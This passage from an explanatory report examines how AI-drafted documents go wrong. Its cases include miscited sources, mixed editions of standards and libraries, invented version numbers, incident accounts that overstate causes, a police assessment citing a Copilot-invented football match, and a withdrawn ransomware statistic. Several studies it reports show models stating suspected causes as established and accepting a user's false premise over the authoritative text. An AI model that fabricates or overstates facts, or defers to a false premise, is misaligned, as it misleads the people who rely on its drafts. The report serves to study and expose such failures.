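The 2026 studies measure detection instead. Liu and colleagues assembled 1,453 citations, each with the passage from the source that should support it. About a third were correct. People had deliberately introduced errors of nine kinds into the rest. Some were simple, such as changing "30% of participants" to 50%. Others required more understanding, such as turning a finding about Twitter into one about all social media. Because the errors were planted, the collection doesn't show how common they are in real papers.

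Liu's team then asked eight recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to classify each citation. Overgeneralised claims and other errors of meaning were the hardest to classify. Letting a model reason before answering raised its score for naming the type of error by 13 points out of 100 on average. When the team rescored the same answers only for whether the model had judged the citation correct or incorrect, the gain shrank to 1.4 points. The labels are partly a matter of judgement. Two researchers who independently labelled the same samples agreed well but not perfectly, with scores of 0.76 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance.

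The models also had an advantage over an ordinary reviewer, because Liu's team gave them the relevant passage. A reviewer has to obtain the source and find the passage, or establish that there isn't one. *ScientistCrew* (2026), which describes AI agents that write and check papers, reports more encouraging results. To test the checking agents, its developers changed citations to point to the wrong papers and broadened claims beyond what the evidence supported. The agents caught every planted error in three repetitions, with no false alarms on the untouched citations and two on the untouched claims. The developers chose these errors themselves, so the result may not carry over to mistakes that authors make without noticing.

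A misquoted source can spread in the same way as a misprint. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) points out that later authors may repeat a miscited claim without returning to the original. *sciwrite-lint*, which presents a program for verifying citations, has already misdescribed the AugMix case as "the same fabricated citation in 16 independent papers". Xu and colleagues did find sixteen papers with the same faulty citation, but it gave a wrong title for a genuine paper. A catalogue search would confirm that their study exists, but only a reader who opened it would notice that *sciwrite-lint* had misdescribed it.

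## Superseded standards and mixed software versions

A claim can match its source exactly and still be wrong if a newer edition has replaced the source. Standards, regulations and software libraries change this way, and the older text usually stays online. An AI draft may give a rule that no longer applies, or combine parts of two editions into a rule found in neither.

### One sentence from two editions

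ISO 9001, the international standard for quality management, covers internal audits in clause 8.2.2 of its 2008 edition and in clause 9.2 of its 2015 edition. The 2008 edition requires a documented procedure for these audits. The 2015 edition no longer requires that procedure, but it does require documented evidence of the audit programme and its results.

Suppose a model drafts a compliance guide containing the line "Clause 9.2 requires a documented procedure for internal audits." The clause number comes from the 2015 edition and the requirement from the 2008 edition, so the line is wrong for both. A reviewer who checks clause 9.2 in the 2015 edition will find that it covers internal audits, and may stop reading before noticing that it doesn't require a documented procedure. The error is easier to catch if the guide instead gives the 2015 requirement with the 2008 clause number, 8.2.2, because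 in the 2015 edition that clause is about determining the requirements for products and services.

Errors like these get into a draft in three ways. The model's training data may contain much more text about an old edition than about its replacement. A search may return passages from the wrong edition because it matches passages by meaning, not by date. And a model may still write what it learned in training even when given the right text.

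### Old versions in the training data

The training-data route is easiest to see in software, because every release has a number and a date. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, gave ten models 1,000 programming questions from the website Stack Overflow. They told each model to write a version number beside every library (a package of ready-made code) that its program used. The median version was 9 to 31 months older than the model's knowledge cutoff.

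The models also settled on the same few releases. For requests, a library that fetches web pages, 75% of the version labels were 2.31.0, although more than 50 versions exist. Older releases appear in many more tutorials and project files than those from just before the cutoff, and Wang and colleagues infer that this imbalance leads models to favour older releases. The age of the questions explains the lag less well, because three-quarters of them date from 2020 to 2022, while the reported median release dates of the versions chosen by individual models are all in 2023 or later.

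The two ends of the range are less certain than the lag itself, because both depend on cutoff dates obtained by asking the models. Six of the ten models had no published cutoff date and were dated this way. The answer from Qwen3.5, which had the 31-month lag, was January 2026, only a month before its release. The answer from Kimi K2.5, which had the 9-month lag, was April 2024, almost two years before its release. GPT-5.4, whose cutoff OpenAI has published, had a lag of about 16 months.

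Of about 26,700 library uses, 2,998 had a version number that matched no published release. Of these, 2,757 were invented numbers that followed the library's numbering style. For example, several models gave version 4.8.0 of the image-processing library OpenCV, whose real releases have a fourth number, as in 4.8.0.74. Like the citations that recombine pieces of real papers, such a number looks right to anyone who knows the library.

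Six models named a version of the numerical library NumPy that came out after their stated training cutoffs. The cutoffs for four of them came from the models' own answers, so those models may have been trained on later text. Later training text can't explain Llama 4 Scout's answer, because Meta released it at the start of April 2025, the same month the NumPy version came out. The model must have continued the version numbering and happened to match a real release.

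Old versions also fail with newer software. Python 3.12 removed a component that many older libraries need during installation. In the team's second set of tasks, 91% of DeepSeek-V3.2's programs installed and passed an automatic check of their library calls under Python 3.10, but only 34% did under Python 3.12.

The study reports that 37% to 56% of tasks, depending on the model, included a library version with a known vulnerability. But whenever a model named no version, the researchers filled in the latest release as of February 2026. The vulnerable version they counted most often, Django 6.0.1, dates from 2026 and appears in the results for all ten models. One of them, GPT-5.4, named no version newer than its August 2025 cutoff, so at least some of the counted vulnerabilities came from the researchers' substitutions.

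Training a model on every version does not solve the problem, because the model must still tell the versions apart. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025) tested this in *GitChameleon 2.0* with 328 Python problems, each of which named the library version to use. The versions came out between 2014 and 2023, so most of the models were probably trained on them. The team ran each program against tests with exactly that version installed.

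The largest commercial models of mid-2025, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly solved 48% to 51% of the problems. One prompt asked for a chart made with version 0.13.0 of the plotting library Seaborn, but GPT-4o mini set the smoothing with `bw`, an option that version had replaced with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`. The option was correct for an earlier release, as the term "documented procedure" was for ISO 9001 in 2008.

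Giving the models relevant documentation helped only moderately. GPT-4.1 rose from 48.5% to 58.5%, and the best result with documentation was 59.4%, from Claude 4 Sonnet. Letting models see the error message from a failed test and try again usually helped more. GPT-4.1 mini, for example, rose from 44% to 68%. Writers of manuals and compliance guides have no equivalent test to flag an error in, say, a sentence about clause 9.2. All these models are now more than a year old, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

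### Search that matches meaning and ignores dates

A typical retrieval system converts each passage into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar numbers. It converts the question in the same way and returns the passages with the closest embeddings. Two editions of the same clause have almost the same meaning, so their embeddings are almost the same. The year or version number in the question has little effect on the question's embedding.

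*VersionRAG* (Stuhlmann, Mathitharan and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from PyTorch, a library for building AI models. Version 2.1 added a setting called `bias` to one component, with a default of True. When someone asks for the default in version 2.0, which lacks the setting, ordinary retrieval ranks the 2.0 page last of seven, because the later pages all discuss `bias` and the 2.0 page doesn't mention it. The model's answer then gives the default as True, as the later pages do. The answer matches its source, so a reader who follows the citation will find the claim there.

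The wrong edition can also be one that has not yet taken effect. A master's thesis, He's *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (2026), tests this on a small scale using official guidance to the UK building regulations. The test took place on 12 September 2026, eighteen days before a set of amendments came into force, and two of the document collections already contained those amendments. With each of these collections, the system presented a future rule as current in answering one of the five questions scored for this error. It also failed both questions that scored whether it attributed a value to the right document.

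Seven questions are far too few to estimate an error rate, but the system did answer correctly when it was asked directly whether a rule was in force. It made its mistake on a question about something else, where it gave the rule without its starting date. An engineer who asks how wide a staircase must be is also not asking directly whether a rule is in force.

### When the right text is not enough

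Even with perfect retrieval, the model must still read the text and apply it to the right date. *Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi et al., 2026) introduces TIDE, a test that measures reading and retrieval separately. It has 3,050 questions on 644 customs documents that the government of Bangladesh issued between 1969 and 2025. Later documents amend earlier ones, so the correct duty rate depends on the date in the question. Nine models answered from memory, then with up to ten clauses found by a search, and finally with the documents used to write each question.

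GPT-5.2 had the highest overall score, 68.5%, when given the right documents. With retrieval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, at 58.1%. GPT-5.2's results on some of the eight kinds of question show which kinds were difficult.

| Kind of question | From memory | With retrieval | With the right documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| A value from one named document | 41.8% | 87.7% | 86.6% |
| The value in force on a given date | 46.4% | 66.7% | 75.3% |
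| The value in force after an interval, such as "three years later" | 11.1% | 32.4% | 59.7% |
| Putting amendments in order of date | 25.7% | 31.4% | 66.2% |
| Answering correctly when the prompt gives a wrong version | 1.8% | 21.5% | 26.7% |
| Average of all eight kinds | 35.4% | 57.1% | 68.5% |

Models are fairly reliable at looking up a value in one document once they have the text. They are less accurate when the answer depends on which of several documents applies. Search does especially badly on the order of amendments, because the history is spread across several clauses and the search misses some of them.

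In the last kind of question, the prompt opens with a confident statement based on the wrong version, and the model has to answer from the right one. GPT-5.2 scored 26.7% with the right documents, and the best model, Kimi K2.5, scored only 27.6%. An engineer who pastes a paragraph from last year's manual into a request for an update gives the model a similar prompt.

Sobhani and colleagues conclude that models tend to follow their own memory rather than an authoritative text. But the false statement in this task is in the prompt, so the result shows that models accept what a user tells them, regardless of what they remember. The scoring is also strict, because for a question with one relevant date, an answer with the right duty rate scores nothing if it omits or misstates the date. There are only 116 questions of this kind, and the mixture of Bangla and English, with dates in two calendars,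 makes the whole collection harder than most company manuals.

TIDE also tests whether a model could serve as a checker. In one task, the model must decide whether a statement about a customs rule is accurate or has had one detail altered. Working from memory, GPT-5.2 flagged 92% of the altered statements and, judging by the published scores, about three-quarters of the accurate ones. With the right documents, it still flagged roughly a third of the accurate ones. From memory, models flagged 79% of altered statements on average but correctly named the altered detail in only 19%.

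In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) test memory against supplied text more directly. They collected 270 changes made to Python libraries after December 2023 and tested 11 models whose training data ended earlier. The changes affected APIs, the named functions through which a program uses a library. Each prompt described one change and asked for a short program that used the new form.

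With only the description, 75% of the programs included some attempt to use the change, and 43% of those ran. Adding the official documentation raised the figures to 93% and 66%. That makes the overall success rate roughly 32% without the documentation and 62% with it. Changes to an existing function were harder than new or replaced functions, perhaps because the old and new versions share a name.

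It is less clear than the paper's title suggests how many of the remaining failures come from the models' memory of old versions. Ashik and colleagues sorted the failures that remained under their best prompt, which added documentation and instructions to reason and self-check. In this group, 195 programs did not apply the change, and about 32 of those, roughly 1% of all attempts, used only the old function. Another 781 attempted the new form but failed to run, most often because of wrong parameters, some of which may be left over from the old version. The models were also small or old, such as Code Llama from 2023 and GPT-4o mini, so the study is weak evidence about the models people use in late 2026.

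### Choosing the version before searching

The most direct remedy is to look up the right version and put it in the prompt. Wang and colleagues tried this on their second set of tasks. The share of Claude Sonnet 4.6's programs that installed and passed the check of library calls rose from 16% to 90%, and the share that passed the tasks' own tests rose from 7% to 46%. GPT-5.4's pass rate on those tests fell slightly from 49%. Telling models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, without naming them, made little difference to most models and made Claude's choices worse.

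Version-aware retrieval automates the lookup. In VersionRAG, every stored passage is labeled with its document and version. A language model identifies which document and version a question concerns, and the system then searches by meaning only among passages from that version. For the PyTorch question, only the 2.0 page would be searched, so the later pages could not outrank it.

Questions about when something changed need another step, because the answer may not be in any single document. The Python 3.13 manual can describe a feature that the 3.12 manual omits, with no note in either that 3.13 introduced it. VersionRAG therefore compares each pair of consecutive versions in advance and stores the differences as separate, searchable records.

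Stuhlmann and colleagues tested VersionRAG with four language models on 869 questions about software documentation. Ordinary retrieval answered 34% to 58% correctly, depending on the model, and VersionRAG answered 84% to 94%. On 547 questions about five amended UK Acts of Parliament, ordinary retrieval answered 21% to 26% correctly and VersionRAG answered 68% to 75%. Another AI model wrote the questions and reference answers. Of 120 reference answers checked, two were wrong and two were partly wrong.

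Most of the gain came from filtering on version labels. With one of the four models, ordinary retrieval scored 40.5% on the software questions, adding a version filter raised this to 85.5%, and the full system, with its stored differences, reached 94.4%. An organisation can therefore get most of the benefit by labelling its documents by edition and filtering on the label, without building the full system.

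Most of the remaining errors involve changes and the law. Even with the stored differences, VersionRAG wrongly answered 14% to 27% of the questions about unstated software changes. Gaps in the archive make such answers less precise. When the researchers removed about three-quarters of the versions, the system named the exact version of a change only 20% of the time, down from 82%. It still placed the change between the right pair of surviving versions in 85% of cases, but that range would not be enough to support a statement such as "added in version 3.13".

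VersionRAG also treats versions as a single sequence, but many products have several versions in development at once. A company may release version 5 while still correcting version 4, so "the previous version" has no single meaning. Mobile-network standards are developed in the same way, and Dong, Yu and colleagues built a system called SpecGuard to handle this (*The Revision Is the Evidence*, 2026).

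3GPP, the organisation that writes these standards, publishes a Change Request for every modification, which gives the reason for the change and lists the clauses it affects. SpecGuard can search 198,553 of these requests. It links about half of them (101,204) to the clause versions they created, and records when 3GPP approved each version and how long it was current. Each question comes with a date and a Release, which is 3GPP's name for a generation of its standards. The system hides everything approved after that date, marks one version of each clause as current for that Release, and keeps older versions available as history.

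The links also track rules that move to another document. For instance, a rule about security counters in clause 6.5 of the 4G specification TS 33.401 continues in clause 6.4.5 of the 5G specification TS 33.501. A draft that paired the old clause number with the new document's name would repeat the ISO 9001 mistake.

A language model then writes a report and must cite a Change Request or a clause version for every claim. A program deletes claims that have no citation and claims about the current rule that cite an outdated version. On 1,240 questions with short factual answers, SpecGuard got 75.2% exactly right, compared with 67.2% for the strongest alternative, a much larger model that read the same kind of records as plain text. In longer reports, the share of unsupported claims fell from 9.4% to 6.2%.

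Much of the improvement came from how the evidence was arranged. Dong and colleagues gave the same model the same records in three arrangements. It answered 51.7% of the questions correctly when the records were unordered, 60.3% when they were sorted by date, and 73.4% when each clause's versions were grouped in sequence with the changes that produced them. The model had every fact it needed in all three cases, so its errors with unordered records came from failing to work out which fact replaced which.

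The team also asked about 300 clauses one day before and one day after a new version appeared. SpecGuard cited the correct version both times in 96.3% of cases, compared with 84.3% for the larger model. It was less accurate at other tasks. A quarter of its short factual answers were still wrong, and 6.2% of the claims in its reports were unsupported, or nearly one in a report with the average 14 claims. Some of the links between 4G and 5G clauses are also uncertain, because a language model confirmed about 9,000 of them and experts audited only 60, of which 95% were right.

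SpecGuard depends on 3GPP's public record of every change. When a publisher replaces a document without providing such a record, someone has to reconstruct the changes by comparing editions, as VersionRAG does. A manual already in circulation will still contain the old rule until someone corrects it. Every question in the SpecGuard tests also stated its date and Release. The engineer drafting the relief-valve chapter would have to supply the same kind of information, starting with which edition of the standard applies to that compressor.

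## Inaccurate incident accounts and unsupported statistics

People read reports on accidents, outages and cyberattacks to prevent similar incidents, so an inaccurate account leads them to fix the wrong problem. An engineer can ask a standard's publisher which edition applies, but there may be no equivalent authority on the cause of an accident, because evidence is often incomplete and the correct finding is sometimes that the cause is unknown.

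### How an account goes wrong

Suppose a factory has recorded that an air hose burst in March, that a worn clamp may have contributed, and that an electrical cabinet caught fire in June. An engineer asks a model to summarise the year's incidents for a safety course. The draft could contain any of these errors.

| Error | Line in the draft | Check that would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented event | "A second hose burst in September." | Look for any record of the event |
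| Wrong cause | "The hose burst because a relief valve stuck." | Read the findings on the March incident |
| Merged events | "The hose burst and set fire to an electrical cabinet." | Compare the date of each detail |
| Suspected cause stated as established | "A worn clamp caused the hose to burst." | Compare the wording with the original |

A search can expose an invented event because no record of it exists. The other errors are harder to find because they involve real events. In the last line, for example, the clamp was in fact worn, and the only error is the omission of "may have", which turns a possibility into a statement of fact.

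In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) removed 26 cases from a collection built to test AI investigators because each case's summary and evidence came from different incidents. GPT-5.6 Sol had extracted the cases from official reports, but the researchers do not say whether the model caused the mix-up.

### A football match that never took place

In autumn 2025, West Midlands Police cited an invented past match between the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv and the London club West Ham in an official assessment of Maccabi's supporters. Maccabi were due to play Aston Villa on 6 November in Birmingham, which the force covers. The city's Safety Advisory Group, through which the council, the police and other services advise on large events, decided that Maccabi's supporters should not attend.

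The chief constable, Craig Guildford, at first told MPs on the Home Affairs Committee that the force had not used AI. In January 2026 he told the committee in a letter that the match had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, told Parliament on 14 January that she had lost confidence in him, and he retired that week.

The false match passed from Copilot to an officer, and then into material for a group that relied on the police for information. Either club's published results would have exposed the error, but the group had little reason to check them because the match was presented as police intelligence, with no sign that it came from an AI assistant.

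The invented match was only one reason for the ban, as the police also relied on accounts of violence around Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024. The police inspectorate found other inaccuracies in the force's material and concluded that confirmation bias had affected how officers gathered and weighed evidence. An officer who already expects trouble is less likely to question a report of a match that seems to confirm it.

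### Causes that officials left open

Bi and colleagues tested whether models can recognise when evidence does not establish a cause. Their main test used official investigations of transport accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects. For each case, they withheld the conclusions and split the facts into items of evidence. The model received a short brief, a few opening items and a list of neutral titles. It could request up to 12 more items at a time, over at most 15 turns. It then had to close the case with a cause, or leave it open and state what was missing.

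Of the 64 cases in this test, officials had determined the cause in 23 and left 41 undetermined. An undetermined case can still have a reference cause, because officials may establish that an engine lost power without establishing why. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash named the reference cause in 84% of cases. It said the cause was determined in all 23 cases where officials had determined it, but also in 17 of the 41 where they had not. In 91% of its answers, it stated as fact something that the evidence only suggested.

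In one such case, a small aircraft failed to climb on its third takeoff attempt and hit trees. A test after the accident found low compression in one cylinder, but the test was unsupervised and the maintenance records were unavailable. Officials attributed the accident to a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, treated the test result as proof of engine failure. Gemini wrote that the reason for the low compression could not be determined, but its verdict left out this caveat and treated the case as settled.

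The 91% figure depends heavily on which model judges the answers. It comes from GPT-6 Sol, which compared each answer with the official finding. Claude Sonnet 5 found overstatement in 55% of the same answers.

| Model | Right cause | Overstated, GPT-6 Sol as judge | Overstated, Claude Sonnet 5 as judge | Right and not overstated, GPT-6 Sol as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54% | 97% | 81% | 3% |
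| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84% | 91% | 55% | 9% |
| Nautil-SFT | 56% | 35% | 11% | 43% |

Nautil-SFT is Qwen3.5-9B further trained on 545 example investigations, many of which ended with the case still open. The training hardly improved its ability to find causes but greatly reduced overstatement. A version trained without the open cases never left a case open. Prompting the original model to keep a ledger of its hypotheses, without this training, still left overstatement at 95%.

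However, the trained model became too cautious. It closed only 45% of the cases it should have closed. When it left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only 32% of the time.

In another test, the team made two versions of each of the 23 cases with a known cause. One version lacked the items that supported the conclusion, and the other lacked the same number of other items. Gemini closed every case when the other items were removed, and 93% when the supporting items were removed. Some of these last closures may be legitimate, because the remaining items could support the same conclusion. GPT-6 Sol's rate fell from 83% to 35%, so not every leading model behaves like Gemini. However, the comparison favours GPT-6 Sol, because the supporting items removed were the ones it had cited.

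The test is also small, and much of the answer can be predicted from a case's source. Most of the American aviation and vehicle-defect cases ended undetermined, while most cases from the other agencies ended with a cause. A rule based only on the source would score 83 out of 100 for its decisions to close a case or leave it open, compared with Gemini's 79.

### Scores that reward the wrong cause

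Companies also use models to diagnose computer outages. For *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports on services from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They removed any sentence that revealed the cause, then gave each model the title and a short summary and asked what had gone wrong.

The team checked 375 of the predicted causes by hand, drawn from three models and covering 125 outages. Of these, 99 (26.4%) matched the published cause, but only seven of the matches were precise. Of the 276 wrong answers, 84 contained invented facts and 73 contained faulty reasoning. The largest group was "other", with 103.

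The models declined to name a cause in only 16 of the 375 cases. Declining would often have been the best response, because a summary that omits the cause may not give enough information to infer it. The scoring counted all 16 as incorrect, which creates the same incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues found in other tests. The strongest of the three models, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so newer models may well do better.

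Most research on this task uses automatic scores instead of manual checks. Two common ones, BLEU and ROUGE, measure how many words or sequences of words a prediction shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "File upload failed because of a load balancer configuration change." The wrong answer "File upload failed because of a database fault" shares six of its eight words with the reference. The correct answer "Engineers misconfigured the system that distributes traffic" shares none, so it scores worse.

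Tran and colleagues found a similar real case. In July 2022, a configuration change to a load balancer, which distributes traffic among servers, stopped Google customers from attaching files to support requests. A model's answer correctly described the failed uploads but attributed them to a "backend service, API, or database", and it still scored well. Descriptions of causes often take the form "A happened due to B", where A is the visible failure and B is the cause. A model can get much of the score by copying A from the summary, without identifying B.

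A third score, BERTScore, compares meanings through embeddings, but it separated good answers from bad ones little better than the other two. For root causes, each model's top answers averaged between 77 and 82 out of 100 on every service. GPT-4.1 scored about 80 to 82, although only 27% of its hand-checked causes were correct. Readers can similarly overrate a draft if they recognise the symptoms it describes and don't check the cause.

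Giving a model similar past cases can correct some of its errors about the cause of an accident. *Multi-Field Hybrid Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Maritime Accident Root Cause Analysis* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes a search system built from 13,329 reports by South Korea's maritime safety tribunal. One test case was an explosion on a ship with an intoxicated crew. From the description alone, the model attributed the explosion to alcohol vapour. When it was given passages from earlier cases, it correctly identified propane gas as the cause.

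Across the whole test, the AI judge's average rating rose from 3.34 to 3.72 out of 5 when the model was given past cases. But the share of answers that identified the right broad group of causes barely changed, from 77.1% to 77.4%. The higher ratings may reflect better detail within those groups, where results improved slightly, or a bias toward answers that sounded more like a tribunal. The model also typically receives passages from 10 to 13 other accidents and could include details from them in its account of the new one, a risk that Kim and Kim did not measure.

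### The claim that AI drives 80% of ransomware attacks

In April 2025, Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues released the working paper *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, which stated that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks in 2023 and 2024. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation's files until it pays. Two of the four authors worked at MIT Sloan, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's business school, and two at Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

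The paper's calculation supports a much narrower claim. Siegel and colleagues classed eight criminal groups as AI-enabled and counted 2,272 attacks by those groups. They divided this by 2,811, which they called the total number of recorded ransomware events, to get 80.83%. Every attack by a group would count even if the group had used a chatbot only once, to translate a ransom note.

That total is misleading, because a later table in the same paper lists ten groups whose attacks for 2024 alone add up to exactly 2,811.

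| Group | Attacks in 2024 | Included in the 2,272 |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | Yes |
| RansomHub | 548 | Yes |
| Play | 340 | No |
| Akira | 314 | Yes |
| Medusa | 199 | No |
| BlackBasta | 189 | Yes |
| ALPHV | 155 | Yes |
| Cactus | 93 | Yes |
| DragonForce | 84 | Yes |
| Funksec | 74 | Yes |
| Total | 2,811 | 2,272 |

An exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the 80.83% appears to be eight groups' share of the attacks carried out by ten groups. The denominator omits every other ransomware group. The paper also labels all ten groups "AI-associated", which would make the share 100%. It gives the period as 2023–2024, though the numbers match 2024 alone, and it swaps the counts for ALPHV and BlackBasta between its two tables.

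The evidence that the eight groups used AI is also weak. The paper cites one source next to each group's count. Four of these are overviews from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The source for Akira warns of AI-driven attacks to come in 2025, after the period in question. The titles of the sources for Cactus and DragonForce refer to particular attacks and do not mention AI use by the groups. Only the source for Funksec, from the security company Check Point, has a title describing the group as AI-powered. Funksec accounts for 74 of the 2,811 attacks, or 2.6%.

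Trade publications repeated the figure in September 2025, usually without the definition. Sivesind (2025), in *When Ransomware Meets AI*, reported that 80.83% of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence" and said the statistic "isn't theoretical". Çelebi (2025), in *MIT Sloan*, wrote that 80% of attacks now relied on AI. TechRadar's headline, *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI*, implied that every attack outside the 80% was carried out without AI. The exaggeration was already in the paper's own summary, in the claim that AI "drives" the attacks.

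Someone checking the claim could also have found Rosenquist's (2025) *Artificial Intelligence Used in 80% of Ransomware Attacks*, which appeared on the author's blog and again on the news site Security Boulevard. All these articles depend on the same paper, which makes this a case of circular reporting. It is easy to trace because the articles name or link to their source. A training slide that said only "80% of ransomware attacks use AI" would be harder to trace.

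Security researchers then attacked the paper. According to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward* (2025), Kevin Beaumont objected that it gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI. Marcus Hutchins, who tracked many of the groups professionally, said they did not use it. In a LinkedIn post, Hutchins also criticised the paper's definition for counting any use of AI by a group, for any purpose. His statement about the groups is informed, but the post includes no records that a reader could check.

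Hutchins added that several of the groups named in the paper had stopped operating before 2023. Two such groups, Maze and Conti, appear in the paper as examples of AI-powered ransomware. The paper also describes WannaCry and NotPetya, malware from 2017, as AI-powered. These errors damage the paper's credibility but don't change its percentage, because none of the four is among the ten groups in the count.

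MIT Sloan removed the paper and promised an updated version. Siegel responded that the paper's main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". The paper had presented 80.83% as such a measurement. Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture* reports that MIT Sloan gave its blog post about the research a more neutral title, and that there was a possible conflict of interest because two MIT professors sat on the board of Safe Security, which funded the collaboration.

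Both outlets also cited Google's AI search summary as evidence against the figure, and Techzine said the feature automatically checks information. But the feature writes its answers from search results, so it may just have repeated the critics. The outlets' other evidence against the paper is much stronger.

None of these critics showed that an AI model had drafted the paper, so the case should not be counted as a hallucination, though it does show how an unsupported statistic can spread. The earlier articles by Sivesind and TechRadar carry no note about the withdrawal, even though the same TechRadar reporter covered both stories.

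The paper's failure also doesn't show that criminals rarely use AI, especially now. Two newer headlines give similar figures, but they measure different things and can't replace the withdrawn figure. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* (2026) uses the word "linked", which could cover anything from a translated email to an automated attack. Palmer's *Two-Thirds of Ransomware Victims Say AI Boosted Attack Effectiveness* (2026) reports what victims believe, and victims often cannot see how an attacker prepared.

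### A similar figure for phishing

The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also stated in its *Threat Landscape 2025* that by early 2025, AI-supported phishing campaigns "reportedly" made up more than 80% of observed social engineering activity worldwide. Phishing uses deceptive messages to obtain passwords or money. Social engineering is a broader term for tricking people that also covers fraudulent phone calls and in-person impersonation.

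In March 2025, the security training company KnowBe4 reported that 82.6% of the phishing emails it analysed showed some use of AI. If ENISA's statement came from that figure, it extended a finding about phishing emails in one company's data to all social engineering worldwide.

The similar numbers do not establish that link, let alone that the two organisations cited each other. ENISA's word "reportedly" does indicate that it was repeating someone else's finding. The original source matters all the more because researchers later found faulty footnotes in the agency's reports. If a security company now quotes ENISA's 80% alongside KnowBe4's 82.6%, readers should not count them as two independent measurements unless they come from different sources.

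### Summaries that widen a claim

The ransomware figure grew as people summarised it, and experiments have found the same tendency in AI summaries. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions that went further than the original. For instance, a summary might change "the treatment was effective in this group of patients" to "the treatment is effective". The present tense turns one group's result into a general claim.

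DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Asking the models to avoid inaccuracies made them overgeneralise more, so an editor who adds "be accurate" to a prompt may get a summary that needs more checking. All ten models tested date from early 2025 or before, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries by people, and reported that the models' were nearly five times as likely to contain broad generalisations. This claim is based on an odds ratio of 4.85, which is not a ratio of probabilities. If 20% of the human summaries contained broad generalisations, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries did, which is less than three times the human rate.

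AI summaries also get numbers wrong. For *Representation of BBC News Content in AI Assistants* (2025), BBC journalists reviewed four assistants' answers to 100 questions about the news. They found that 19% of the answers that cited BBC content introduced factual errors, including wrong numbers and dates. A reviewer can catch a wrong number by comparing it with the source, but a missing denominator is easier to overlook. If a summary includes the figure "80% of attacks" but omits which attacks the source counted, the percentage still matches the source.

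## Why reviewers miss errors in AI-drafted documents

Most reviewers don't have time to check every sentence of a long document, so they have to choose which ones to check. The colleague who reviewed the compressor manual would probably have stopped at a clumsy sentence or a vague interval. She had no reason to stop at the relief-valve line, which was clear, precise and correctly laid out.

### Clues that AI drafts weaken

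Reviewers look for fluent wording, correct format, specific detail and a trusted author. In text written by people, these tend to indicate knowledge of the subject. Someone who doesn't understand relief valves will often write about them awkwardly, and someone who cites a clause number has usually looked at the standard. A model can write a wrong figure as fluently as a right one and add a clause number without any source. The engineer's name on the cover is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it was, because the engineer may not have written or checked every sentence.

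Suppose a document makes 100 claims, of which 10 are wrong, and a reviewer checks only the claims that read awkwardly. If a person wrote it, perhaps half of the wrong claims and a tenth of the right ones read awkwardly, so the reviewer checks 14 claims and finds five errors. If a model wrote it, and only a tenth of the wrong claims and a tenth of the right ones read awkwardly, the reviewer checks 10 claims and finds one error, which is no better than choosing claims at random. These figures are invented, but they show how checking awkward claims, a sensible habit with human drafts, can stop working without the reviewer noticing.

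An early study, *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir et al., 2024), found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. The model is now obsolete, so that error rate is only of historical interest. Twelve programmers who compared ChatGPT's answers with human ones overlooked the misinformation 39% of the time. They preferred ChatGPT's answers 35% of the time, partly because those answers were thorough and well worded.

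Fluent wording plausibly makes people defer to a model more, but this is not yet proven. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, found no study that tested this directly.

There is better evidence that readers judge a text partly by who is said to have written it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes experiments by Fiedler and Döpke in which evaluators read identical academic texts labelled as human or AI work. They favoured the texts labelled human, even when the label was false, and struggled to tell human from AI writing without labels. Labelling a draft as AI work might therefore make a reviewer more sceptical, but a reviewer who rates a text lower does not necessarily find more of its errors.

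### The cost of checking every claim

If the clues don't work, reviewers have to check everything. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) timed people as they checked short AI-written answers against a news article. With the full article available, each correct judgement took an average of 45.8 seconds. Checking a manual takes longer, because the reviewer must first find the right standard and then the right clause.

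The compressor reviewer had sixty pages and one afternoon. If each page makes ten claims that someone could check, the manual makes 600.

| Time per claim | Hours for 600 claims | Share checked in four hours |
|---|---|---|
| 45.8 seconds | 7.6 | 52% |
| 2 minutes | 20 | 20% |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 4% |

At five minutes per claim, a full check takes more than a working week, which could cancel out the time saved by drafting with AI. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes a study of AI-drafted replies to patients, based on 146,000 conversations at a rural health system. The researchers concluded that doctors may spend longer editing the drafts than they would writing replies themselves.

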